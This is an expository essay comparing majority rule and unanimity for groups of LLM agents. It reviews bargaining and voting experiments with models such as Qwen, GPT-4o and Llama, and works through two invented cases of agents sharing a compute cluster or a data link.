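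### A compromise that never reached the ballot

In later experiments, Ali used Qwen3-Next-80B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reduced the choice to four plans. All these games used unanimity. Before the proposer made its offer, the member who stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could publicly request a different one. The payoffs in the first case were:

| Plan | Proposer | Second member | Third member | Members who gain |
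|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second member | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| No deal | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The second member voted no and the other two voted yes, so everyone received the no-deal payoffs. The proposer got 36 points less than it would have under the plan, and the third member got 29 less. The plan would have left the second member's constituency nine points worse off, so that member wasn't a holdout, though someone who saw only the ballots might blame it. It had already asked for a plan that would benefit all three members.

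The proposer didn't have to grant that request to get a deal. The other compromise would have paid it 57 points, six more than the requested plan, and still left both responders better off. With probability p of passing, the 77-point plan had an expected payoff of 77p + 41(1 − p), which exceeds 57 only if p is above 44 per cent. To justify offering it, the proposer would have had to believe that the second member was almost as likely as not to vote for a plan that left it worse off.

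Majority rule would have passed the 77-point plan. If the points are comparable across constituencies, that plan also had the largest total, 181 compared with 169 for the requested plan. Guttman's objection to unanimity is based on this kind of case. The proposer could have given the second member 10 of its 77 points and left everyone better off than with no deal, but the game didn't allow payments.

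So the veto protected the second member from a loss. The group missed the gain from a compromise because of the proposer's choice, and it would have adopted neither compromise even without the veto.

### Counting who gains

Ali repeated this test in 60 new games. In each, two copies of the proposer received the same payoffs, request and reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received the last column of the table, which shows how many members would gain from each plan.

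Without that column, 6 of the 60 games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone. With it, 31 did, an increase of 42 percentage points, with a cautious 95 per cent interval from 19 to 59. In 26 games, only the copy with the column reached such an agreement, and in one game only the copy without it did.

In all 60 games, one member asked for a mutually beneficial plan. Across both versions, the proposers made 37 offers that benefited everyone, and all of them passed. They also made 83 offers that would have harmed the member who had made the request, and that member rejected every one.

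Qwen's responders behaved as the standard theory assumes, but their task was easier than the proposer's because each saw its own payoff from the offer next to its payoff from no deal. The proposer had the information to predict their votes but usually failed to use it. Among the students in Oxford, the problem came more from responders who refused profitable offers.

Qwen negotiated poorly even with the count. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer picking at random would have chosen one of them half the time. Qwen did so 52 per cent of the time with the count and 10 per cent without it. With the count, it may have chosen a plan marked with a three without working out how anyone would vote. Always putting the requested plan to a vote would have given the members a mutually beneficial plan in all 60 games, though Ali did not run that procedure.

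An earlier set of 60 games gave a similar result, with mutually beneficial agreements rising from 1 to 37 when the count came with a reminder of the three-vote requirement. The two sets used different games, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the reminder. GPT-4.1 also seemed to benefit from help. Ali went back to the 12 unanimous conflicts, told the proposer to assume that members vote for gains and against losses, and gave it a count of who would gain. It offered the compromise nine times, compared with once under the standard instructions, though nobody voted on those offers.

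The count was not tested in Ali's majority games, where it might have less effect. In the first case, the 77-point plan benefits two members, which is enough for it to pass, so showing a count of two beside it would give a selfish proposer no reason to choose a different plan.

### How far these results reach

Ali's paper is a single-author preprint, and its comparison of the two rules uses 12 conflict games. Each game supplied two of the 24 outcomes, so the outcomes aren't independent. Ali designed the later experiments in response to earlier failures and did not adjust the statistics for the whole series of tests. The evidence for the effect of the count is stronger, because it comes from 60 paired games and Ali fixed the main comparison before collecting the data.

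The games were also much simpler than most negotiations. Everyone's payoffs were known, there were only a few plans, and the final offer could not be revised, so a failed vote ended the game. With another round, the same proposer might have learned from the rejection and offered a compromise. Neither model was among the strongest available when the paper appeared.

Using the same model for every agent may also matter. In an experiment reported in *NomicLaw* (2025), models proposed rules and voted on them. They voted for their own proposals more often when the whole group was the same model than when the group was mixed. In all-Llama 2 groups, for example, agents backed their own proposals 87 per cent of the time. Results varied widely between groups, so the finding is a reason to test mixed groups but not a reliable basis for predicting their behaviour.

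### When agents can try again

*RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gave three agents ten rounds, instead of one final offer, to divide 100 units each of three goods. Each agent strongly preferred a different good. All three ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and had instructions to maximise their own utility. In every round they exchanged messages, proposed divisions and voted. The agents started with nothing, and an approved division stood until the group replaced it.

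| Average over 100 groups | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility after 3 rounds, as a share of the maximum | 80% | 34% |
| Total utility after 10 rounds, as a share of the maximum | 80% | 48% |
| Lowest agent's utility as a share of the highest agent's | 64% | 88% |
| Rounds in which total utility did not change | 71% | 93% |

After ten rounds, groups under unanimity averaged a lower utility than they would have had from an equal split of every good, which any agent could have proposed in the first round. Each agent's utility was a product of the amounts it received, with an exponent of 0.8 on its favourite good and 0.1 on each of the other two. The best division gives each agent 80 units of its favourite and 10 of each of the others, for a utility of about 52.8. An equal split gives each agent a utility of 33.3, or 63 per cent of that maximum.

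The last row of the table suggests why. If total utility stayed the same in 93 per cent of rounds, it changed an average of only 0.7 times per group over the ten rounds, so at least three groups in ten never approved a division that had any value.

The voting method made unanimity harder than it is in most of the experiments with people. Each agent picked one proposal from a list that included its own, instead of voting yes or no on a single proposal. An agent could therefore block the other proposals by voting for its own, even if it preferred all of them to getting nothing. If three agents each picked one of three proposals at random, at least two would agree 78 per cent of the time, but all three only 11 per cent. An ordinary veto is therefore probably less harmful than the experiment suggests.

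The third agent did better under majority rule than the theory predicts. Two agents could have taken everything, but the lowest utility still averaged 64 per cent of the highest. This ratio was higher under unanimity, but it measures only how evenly the agents shared what they had, not how much they had.

Cho and colleagues also varied the number of agents under majority rule. Groups of five reached 75 per cent of the maximum and groups of four reached 65 per cent, although both needed three votes. Buchanan and Tullock's point about replacing a holdout explains this well, since a proposer can do without two agents in a group of five but only one in a group of four.

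Stronger models did better under majority rule. With three agents, the full-sized GPT-4o reached 91 per cent of the maximum and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reached 97 per cent. Cho and colleagues did not run these models under unanimity, so the gap between the rules might shrink with better agents.

### Finding an answer and dividing a gain

The choice of rule made almost no difference when the same agents had nothing to divide. In a second task, Cho and colleagues asked three agents to predict how a viewer would rate a film. One agent had basic facts about the film and the viewer, another had the viewer's ratings of other films, and the third had other people's ratings of the film. After ten rounds, the average error was 0.88 points under unanimity and 0.86 under majority rule.

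Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, found much the same on questions with correct answers. They gave groups of three Llama 3 agents six sets of problems, including exam questions and murder mysteries. The agents discussed each problem until enough of them agreed. On every set, accuracy under majority and unanimity differed by at most 2.3 points with the smaller model and 2 points with the larger one. Groups took somewhat longer under unanimity. On a test of general knowledge, they agreed in the first round 60 per cent of the time under unanimity and 80 per cent under majority rule.

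The study's best-known result comes from comparing discussion until agreement, at any of these thresholds, with voting on the agents' separate answers after three rounds of discussion. Voting did better on reasoning problems by an average of 13.2 points, and seeking agreement did better on knowledge questions by 2.8. A large part of the gap on reasoning problems came from the murder mysteries, where the smaller model scored 55 per cent with voting and 28 per cent with agreement. The larger model scored 60 per cent with voting and 61 per cent with agreement. Kaesberg and colleagues explain that the smaller model failed to follow the prompt in the groups that sought agreement.

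A group dividing money can learn little from either comparison. When agents look for a correct answer, they all succeed or fail together, like the students in Bonn who guessed the colour of a jar. An agent loses nothing by giving up its own answer for a better one, so it has no reason to demand something in return for agreeing. When agents divide money, one may vote no to ask for a larger share.

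Agreeable agents also cause different problems when a group is choosing an answer than when it is negotiating. In one version of the vote, Kaesberg and colleagues let agents approve as many answers as they liked, and 59 per cent of discussions failed to reach a decision because agents approved so many that the answers tied. That is a nuisance for a group that needs one answer, but an agent that approves nearly anything in a negotiation may give away what it was supposed to protect.

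### Offers from models and from people

There is some evidence for that risk. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in a trading game. Players in groups of three started with coloured chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player privately valued the other colours at between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing a swap, which went ahead if either of the other two accepted.

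In the version with three colours, people captured 59 per cent of the possible gain and GPT-4o 62 per cent. Gemini did worse. A program written for the game captured the most, although players often rejected its offers. It updated its estimates of the other players' values after each response.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but bargained differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and other people rejected these offers fairly often. The language models offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and often proposed trades that would leave them worse off. Other copies of the same model usually accepted. The models sometimes missed better trades because they had already given away the chips they needed.

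These offers were generous, unlike those Ali found, but the tasks also differed. Ali's proposers could see every payoff and had to pick from a short menu, in which the largest number for their own constituency stood out. In the trading game, a model had to invent an offer without knowing what the chips were worth to anyone else. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations and an aversion to unequal outcomes may have contributed to the generosity. Someone choosing a rule would be unwise to assume that models are generally either generous or greedy.

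The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of a veto. Only the two traders had to consent, so neither majority rule nor unanimity applied. People played only with people, and each model played only with copies of itself. A model that makes generous offers to another copy might do much worse against people who learn to exploit it.

### Newer models and mixed groups

Stronger models don't necessarily reach agreement more easily. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation over 15 turns, with an authority ready to decide whatever they left unresolved. Without structured notes on the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement. These failed runs included all 45 in which GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model newer than GPT-4.1, used its reasoning mode. In those 45 runs, it made a counterproposal on every turn.

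Agreement became common, occurring in 141 of 180 runs, when agents kept short notes on their own concessions, the others' concessions and the issues still open. Giving agents a ready-made summary of who had softened did not help. Ali's ready-made count did help, possibly because it identified plans that could pass, whereas agents given the summary still had to find one.

Andric's agents may sometimes have been right to refuse a deal. They faced no penalty for waiting for the authority, and the game had no numerical payoffs that would show whether a deal was better. Agreement was possible, since simple programs that conceded more as the deadline approached reached it in 14 of 15 runs. But the game had no formal vote, so the experiment can't show what a different voting threshold would have done. Andric counted a run as an agreement if at least two parties kept making concessions near the end,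 or if nearly all of them supported the outcome.

Studies in which agents choose leaders or laws give conflicting impressions of how a majority treats a minority. In *LLM Economist* (2025), three workers in a simulated society used majority rule to elect someone to set taxes. Two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and voted on their own laws. When there were too few fish for all five, they wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down, refusing to sacrifice anyone even to prevent collapse.

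Two other recent studies have designs that could help compare the rules. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), parties with private scores bargain over a limited number of rounds, and the first deal that passes is final. Comparing voting rules in this setting could measure delay and missed agreements separately, which Ali's single offer does not allow. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) studies three-player coalitions that mix players labelled human and AI. Agreements that included all three players became more common over the rounds, but the study compares labels, not decision rules.

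None of these newer studies appears to compare majority rule with unanimity, either for stronger models or for groups that mix people with agents. The direct comparisons for self-interested agents are still Ali's 12 conflict games and the division of goods by Cho and colleagues. In both, unanimity led to fewer agreements and less unequal treatment than majority rule. But one study allowed only a single final offer, and the other made agents choose among rival proposals. Nobody has yet shown how much of the difference would remain if capable agents could vote yes or no, see why an offer failed and try again.

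## Choosing a rule for disputes among AI agents, worked through in two cases

Anyone choosing a rule for AI agents now has to reason mostly from bargaining models and evidence about people. Two invented cases show how. In the cluster case, nine agents with different owners share a set of linked computers, and the company that runs the computers enforces the agents' decisions. In the rivals case, nine agents work for organisations that can damage one another, and nobody can enforce the agents' decisions.

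### What changes when the members are software

Software can finish a round of bargaining much faster than people can. Suppose a day's delay destroys a tenth of the surplus. Then δ is 0.9 if a round takes a day and 0.999 if it takes 14 minutes. In the most aggressive equilibrium under unanimity in Miettinen and Vanberg's model, nine members whose demands bind half the time keep 17 per cent of the surplus when δ is 0.9 and 95 per cent when it is 0.999. (In their 2023 version, the figures are 27 and 97 per cent.) The agents still need 51 rounds on average, but at 14 minutes each, these take only half a day.

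This advantage depends on demands failing as often per round as they did when rounds were slow. An owner may write a minimum share into its agent's code and leave it there for a month. If nine agents each have orders to refuse less than 12 per cent, their demands add up to 108 per cent, and every vote under unanimity will fail while those orders stand. The model rules out demands that last this long. Even if each demand had a 50 per cent chance of failing each day, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of failing in any 14-minute period, and the most aggressive equilibrium would preserve almost nothing.

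Owners can also slow the agents down by insisting on approving each plan. Under the unanimity rule in *SoK* (2026), a study of infrastructure for agents that trade, a decision stays pending while any vote is missing, so a member can block a plan by doing nothing. If each of nine owners replies in time with probability 0.95, all nine do so 63 per cent of the time, and at least eight 93 per cent of the time. A group voting on a yes-or-no question may not need to wait for everyone. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026) derives a rule for closing a vote early, which requires less evidence to stop when the group expects fewer further votes.

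Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) warns that giving such agents different prompts or roles may not remove their shared biases. Adding more votes doesn't necessarily help either. In *SoK*, committees drawn from eight models judged the same 120 requests. Approvals below a reference level ranged from 19 to 67 for single models and from 42 to 50 for committees of seven voting by majority. The larger committees were more consistent, but their median was about the same.

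When agents are dividing a gain, however, two copies of one model might not vote alike. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. The two copies may end up competing.

More seriously, an owner can add copies of its agent to gain votes, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If every agent has a vote, an owner that adds eight copies to a group of nine controls nine of the 17 votes, a simple majority. If the rule allows one dissenting vote, a single extra copy gives its owner a veto. Copies add no voting power under unanimity, but they may still get their owner a larger share of the surplus. If all agents expect equal shares, an owner with two agents out of ten expects a fifth instead of a ninth.

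Groups should therefore count votes and shares by owner, but that requires knowing who the owners are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals (the people the agents act for).

### Nine agents sharing a cluster

In the cluster case, suppose each owner already has 100 hours of computing time a week. A better schedule would free another 1,000 hours, which the agents must divide. The owners take a day to approve or reject each plan, and every failed round destroys a tenth of the gain. Each agent tries to get its owner as many hours as it can.

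The table gives the weekly hours in Baron and Ferejohn's equilibrium. "Protected" means that the operator won't let a majority take the 100 hours an owner already has. The last two rows give the guaranteed total that a cautious owner, who values hours at their square root, would accept in place of its uncertain total.

| | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's total, protected | 700 | 400 | 300 |
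| Proposer's total, unprotected | 1,100 | 500 | 300 |
| Each paid responder's total | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Owners left out | four | one | none |
| Total for each owner left out, protected | 100 | 100 | – |
| Total for each owner left out, unprotected | 0 | 0 | – |
| An owner's chance of being left out | 44% | 11% | 0% |
| Value to a cautious owner, protected | 187 | 205 | 210 |
| Value to a cautious owner, unprotected | 99 | 182 | 210 |

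If the majority can take existing hours, simple majority is worth 99 hours to a cautious owner, less than the 100 the owner has now. That owner would rather stay out of the group, even though the schedule more than doubles the group's total.

These values assume that the first plan passes. If each paid responder accepts nine times out of ten, the group keeps about 95 per cent of the gain under five of nine, 90 per cent under eight of nine and 88 per cent under unanimity. Eight of nine does little better than unanimity because a single refusal from a paid responder still defeats the plan.

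The two rules differ more when demands can be binding. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, binding demands cause no delay if eight of nine parties must agree. Under unanimity, if demands bind half the time, the parties lose between 9 and 83 per cent of the gain, depending on the equilibrium.

If existing hours are protected, unanimity is worth only five hours more to a cautious owner than a rule requiring eight of nine votes, and losing about 4 per cent of the gain would cancel that advantage. If the hours are unprotected, unanimity remains better until it loses about 26 per cent of the gain. The operator should therefore protect existing hours and require eight votes. If the operator can't protect them and the agents' demands are moderate, requiring all nine votes becomes attractive.

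The next table starts from protected holdings and eight of nine, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Preferred rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A majority can take existing hours | 9 of 9, if demands are moderate | Worth about 200 hours to a cautious owner, compared with 182 |
| Agents approve plans themselves in 14-minute rounds | 9 of 9, unless demands are very aggressive | Worth 206 to 211 hours, compared with 208 |
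| The same, but with minimum shares fixed in code | 8 of 9 | Unanimity may never produce an agreement |
| Two agents always vote together | 7 of 9 | The pair can block eight of nine, and seven is still worth 200 hours |
| The group divides new hours every week, with random partners | 5 of 9 | Owners are left out in some weeks and included in others |

The last change matters because many groups of agents will divide things repeatedly. Under a five-of-nine rule, an owner's gain in a single week typically differs from the average of 111 hours by 179 hours, but its average weekly gain over 50 weeks typically differs by only 25. The owner then has little reason to give anything up for protection against exclusion, as long as the same owners aren't left out every time.

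A majority of five may still settle too early if the gain could grow. If new machines had an even chance of doubling the gain after a failed round, five agents would take the 1,000 hours now, but if eight had to agree, they would wait.

### Nine rivals with no enforcer

In the rivals case, the agents work for nine trading firms that share a data link. A timetable for using the link would create a surplus of 1. Any agent can attack the others' systems, and it would gain 0.05 after subtracting its losses from the fight.

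With δ = 0.9, simple majority gives the proposer 0.6, four partners 0.1 each and the other four agents nothing. The four who get nothing would each do better by fighting. If a fight destroyed the agreement and left every agent with 0.05, the nine would have 0.45 in total instead of 1.

A guaranteed minimum of 0.05 changes the division to 0.4 for the proposer, 0.1 for each of four partners and 0.05 for each of the other four, so nobody gains by fighting. The proposer gives up 0.2, less than the 0.55 it would lose in a fight.

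A proposer might not offer the 0.05 voluntarily, though. It would expect to get more by keeping 0.6 and risking a fight if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 36 per cent. It may judge that chance poorly, as proposers in Ali's experiments repeatedly offered plans that harmed a voter who was certain to reject them. Every plan should therefore be required to include the guarantee.

Someone also has to verify the 0.05 that each agent could secure by fighting. An agent that persuades the group it could secure 0.1 gets a guarantee of 0.1, and if every agent does so, the proposer's share falls to 0.2. Honest claims are hard to prove too, because an agent that demonstrates its attack shows its rivals which weakness to repair.

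An outside auditor could test copies of the agents in a sealed simulation, but the firms would then have to trust the auditor. In *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) discusses this problem for agents that control buildings. He proposes that a separate program check their decisions before the equipment acts on them, and asks who will audit that program, how it will declare its margin of error and what recourse there will be when it is wrong. In his invented example, the program predicts a temperature of 27.5 degrees in a building with a limit of 28, and rejects the plan because its margin of error is one degree.

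The firms could treat the fighting payoff in the same way. If the auditor estimates it at 0.05, with a margin of error of 0.02, the guarantee should be 0.07. The proposer would then keep 0.32, which is 0.08 less than with a guarantee of 0.05.

Unanimity doesn't require an auditor to verify what each agent could get by fighting, because an agent that could do better by fighting can vote no. In the stationary equilibrium, the proposer keeps 0.2 and everyone else gets 0.1. But if demands bind half the time, an agent can expect only 0.018 in the most aggressive equilibrium, which is less than it can get by fighting. In the mildest equilibrium it can expect 0.101 and has good reason to keep bargaining. So unanimity suits the rivals if nobody can verify the fighting payoff and demands are moderate, while a majority with a guarantee is safer if the payoff is verifiable but demands are rigid.

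Neither rule can prevent a fight if agents can gain too much by fighting. If each agent could secure more than 0.1 that way, even the partners given a share would reject the majority's plan. If each of the nine could secure 0.12, keeping the peace would take 1.08, but there is only 1 to divide. The firms would have to reduce the gains from attacking, for example by improving their defences. Copies are also a danger here, since a firm with five agents could claim five guarantees.

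The agents may not create an enforcer themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) had six agents write their own rules by majority vote in three games. In 30 runs, no agent proposed that members pay to punish one another, although a separate search program found such a rule for one of the games. The agents sometimes proposed milder sanctions, such as a 5 per cent penalty for contributing too little, but their rules mostly relied on voluntary compliance. The study used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, so other agents may behave differently.

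A similar choice arises in proposals for agreements between rival states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers who should approve updates to rules built into AI chips. A supermajority might approve an update that slows down the chips one state depends on, so the paper says major states would probably insist on a veto. It adds that some people may want a supermajority to have power over a single state, to prevent a concentration of power. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lets a technical body act quickly but gives each member of an executive council a veto over its decisions.

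### Signs that a group has the wrong rule

Lone vetoes are common under unanimity even when nobody is holding out. If each of eight responders rejects a plan one time in ten, exactly one will reject it in 38 per cent of votes. Repeated vetoes by the same member are more suspicious. If lone vetoes fell randomly among nine members, the same member would cast three in a row only once in 81 times.

The group should then look at what that member asked for and what others offered it. If the member rejected plans that would have benefited it, the group may need a lower threshold. If every plan would have harmed the member, as in Ali's games, the veto is protecting it as intended, and the proposers need to change their offers.

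Under majority rule, the corresponding sign is that the same members keep getting nothing. If a proposal needs five of nine votes and proposers choose partners at random, the chance that at least one member is left out ten times in a row is below 0.3 per cent. A group where this happens probably has a fixed coalition, and the argument that exclusion averages out no longer holds. The group should then raise the threshold or guarantee each member a minimum share.

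Another warning sign is that members don't carry out decisions that have passed, or start preparing to leave. A higher threshold may not help, because each outvoted member may still lose as much by obeying.

A decision can also meet a high threshold with the support of only a few members. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) describes a blockchain whose holders vote in proportion to their stake. Only 15.7 per cent of the total stake was active in March 2026, so a proposal needing 67 per cent of the active stake could pass with about 10.5 per cent of the total. According to a study cited in *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), participation in online organisations of this kind averages 6.3 per cent, and the top tenth of voters control 76.2 per cent of the voting power.

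Sometimes the problem is how the ballot presents a proposal rather than how many votes it needs. In the fishery experiment in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents voted on versions of a law that would remove a member. When a preview named the member who would be removed immediately, 8 per cent of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects, 55 per cent of votes were in favour. Showing the agents the law's full code did not close the gap. If a harmful plan passes because voters don't notice who will lose, requiring more votes may not stop it.

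The same experiment shows why a group should consider compensation before changing its threshold. When the fishery could not feed all five agents, groups voting by majority lasted the full 12 rounds without anyone starving in 2.5 per cent of runs. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised that share to 15 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Starting with a shared reserve raised it to 27.5 per cent, and nearly all of the successful groups kept all five members.

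### What published proposals recommend

Proposals for governing groups of AI agents tend to treat voting as a way to catch errors or sabotage, and the threshold they recommend depends on which one they are designed to catch. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes honest mistakes and uses majority voting, which needs 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f wrong ones, so nine agents can tolerate four. Standard methods for tolerating malicious agents need 3f + 1 agents, so nine can tolerate only two.

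According to *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), when up to f of n agents may be faulty, it takes more than (n + f)/2 matching votes to show that most honest agents agree. If three of nine agents may be faulty, the group needs seven votes, because at least four must then come from the six honest agents. An experiment in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) uses a similar threshold, stopping discussion once 66 per cent of all agents, or six in a group of nine, vote to stop.

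Such calculations have little bearing on dividing a gain, because they don't account for an honest agent that votes no to get a larger share.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to the cluster case. Its agents belong to different owners and write binding rules for shared work. Ruan and Zhang favour a form of majority rule in which each agent has one vote and ranks all the proposals, and the proposal that does best in head-to-head comparisons wins. At least 60 per cent of agents must take part. If only six of nine vote, four can decide the outcome, which is fewer than a majority of all nine. Agents must put down a deposit when they register, which makes copies expensive, and the system checks for agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar. Only humans can change the most basic rules. Ruan and Zhang set out a plan to test the system with up to 1,000 agents but report no results.

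Ghoroghi favours something close to unanimity for basic rules. Changing one requires human approval and the consent of every class of affected party, such as a building's tenants. Ordinary rules need only the consent of the parties they bind. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) uses unanimity with mutual vetoes as its baseline, which is expected to accept the fewest proposals.

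Other proposals vary the threshold with the decision. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), riskier changes need more approvals from more diverse evaluators, some of whom have a veto. When there are too few votes to approve or reject a change, the system escalates the decision. *Resourced Authority* (2026) makes starting an AI agent at least as hard as halting one. It also gives broad support extra weight by adding up the square roots of contributions and squaring the total. One person who contributes 4 units counts as 4, while four people who contribute 1 each count as 16. An owner could exploit this by splitting its contribution among copies of its agent.

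*Toward Web 4.0* proposes capping the share of votes that AI agents can hold, though no existing online organisation of this type enforces such a cap. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends identity checks for important roles and deposits that dishonest voters lose, because an attacker may find it easier to capture enough votes than to break into any single system.

Agents also need a common way to communicate whatever rule a group chooses. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) examines what MCP, A2A and ACP, three standards for connecting agents, cannot express. Its list of requirements draws on parliamentary procedure and includes a quorum, majority voting, a record of who dissented and a way to refer a dispute to a human.
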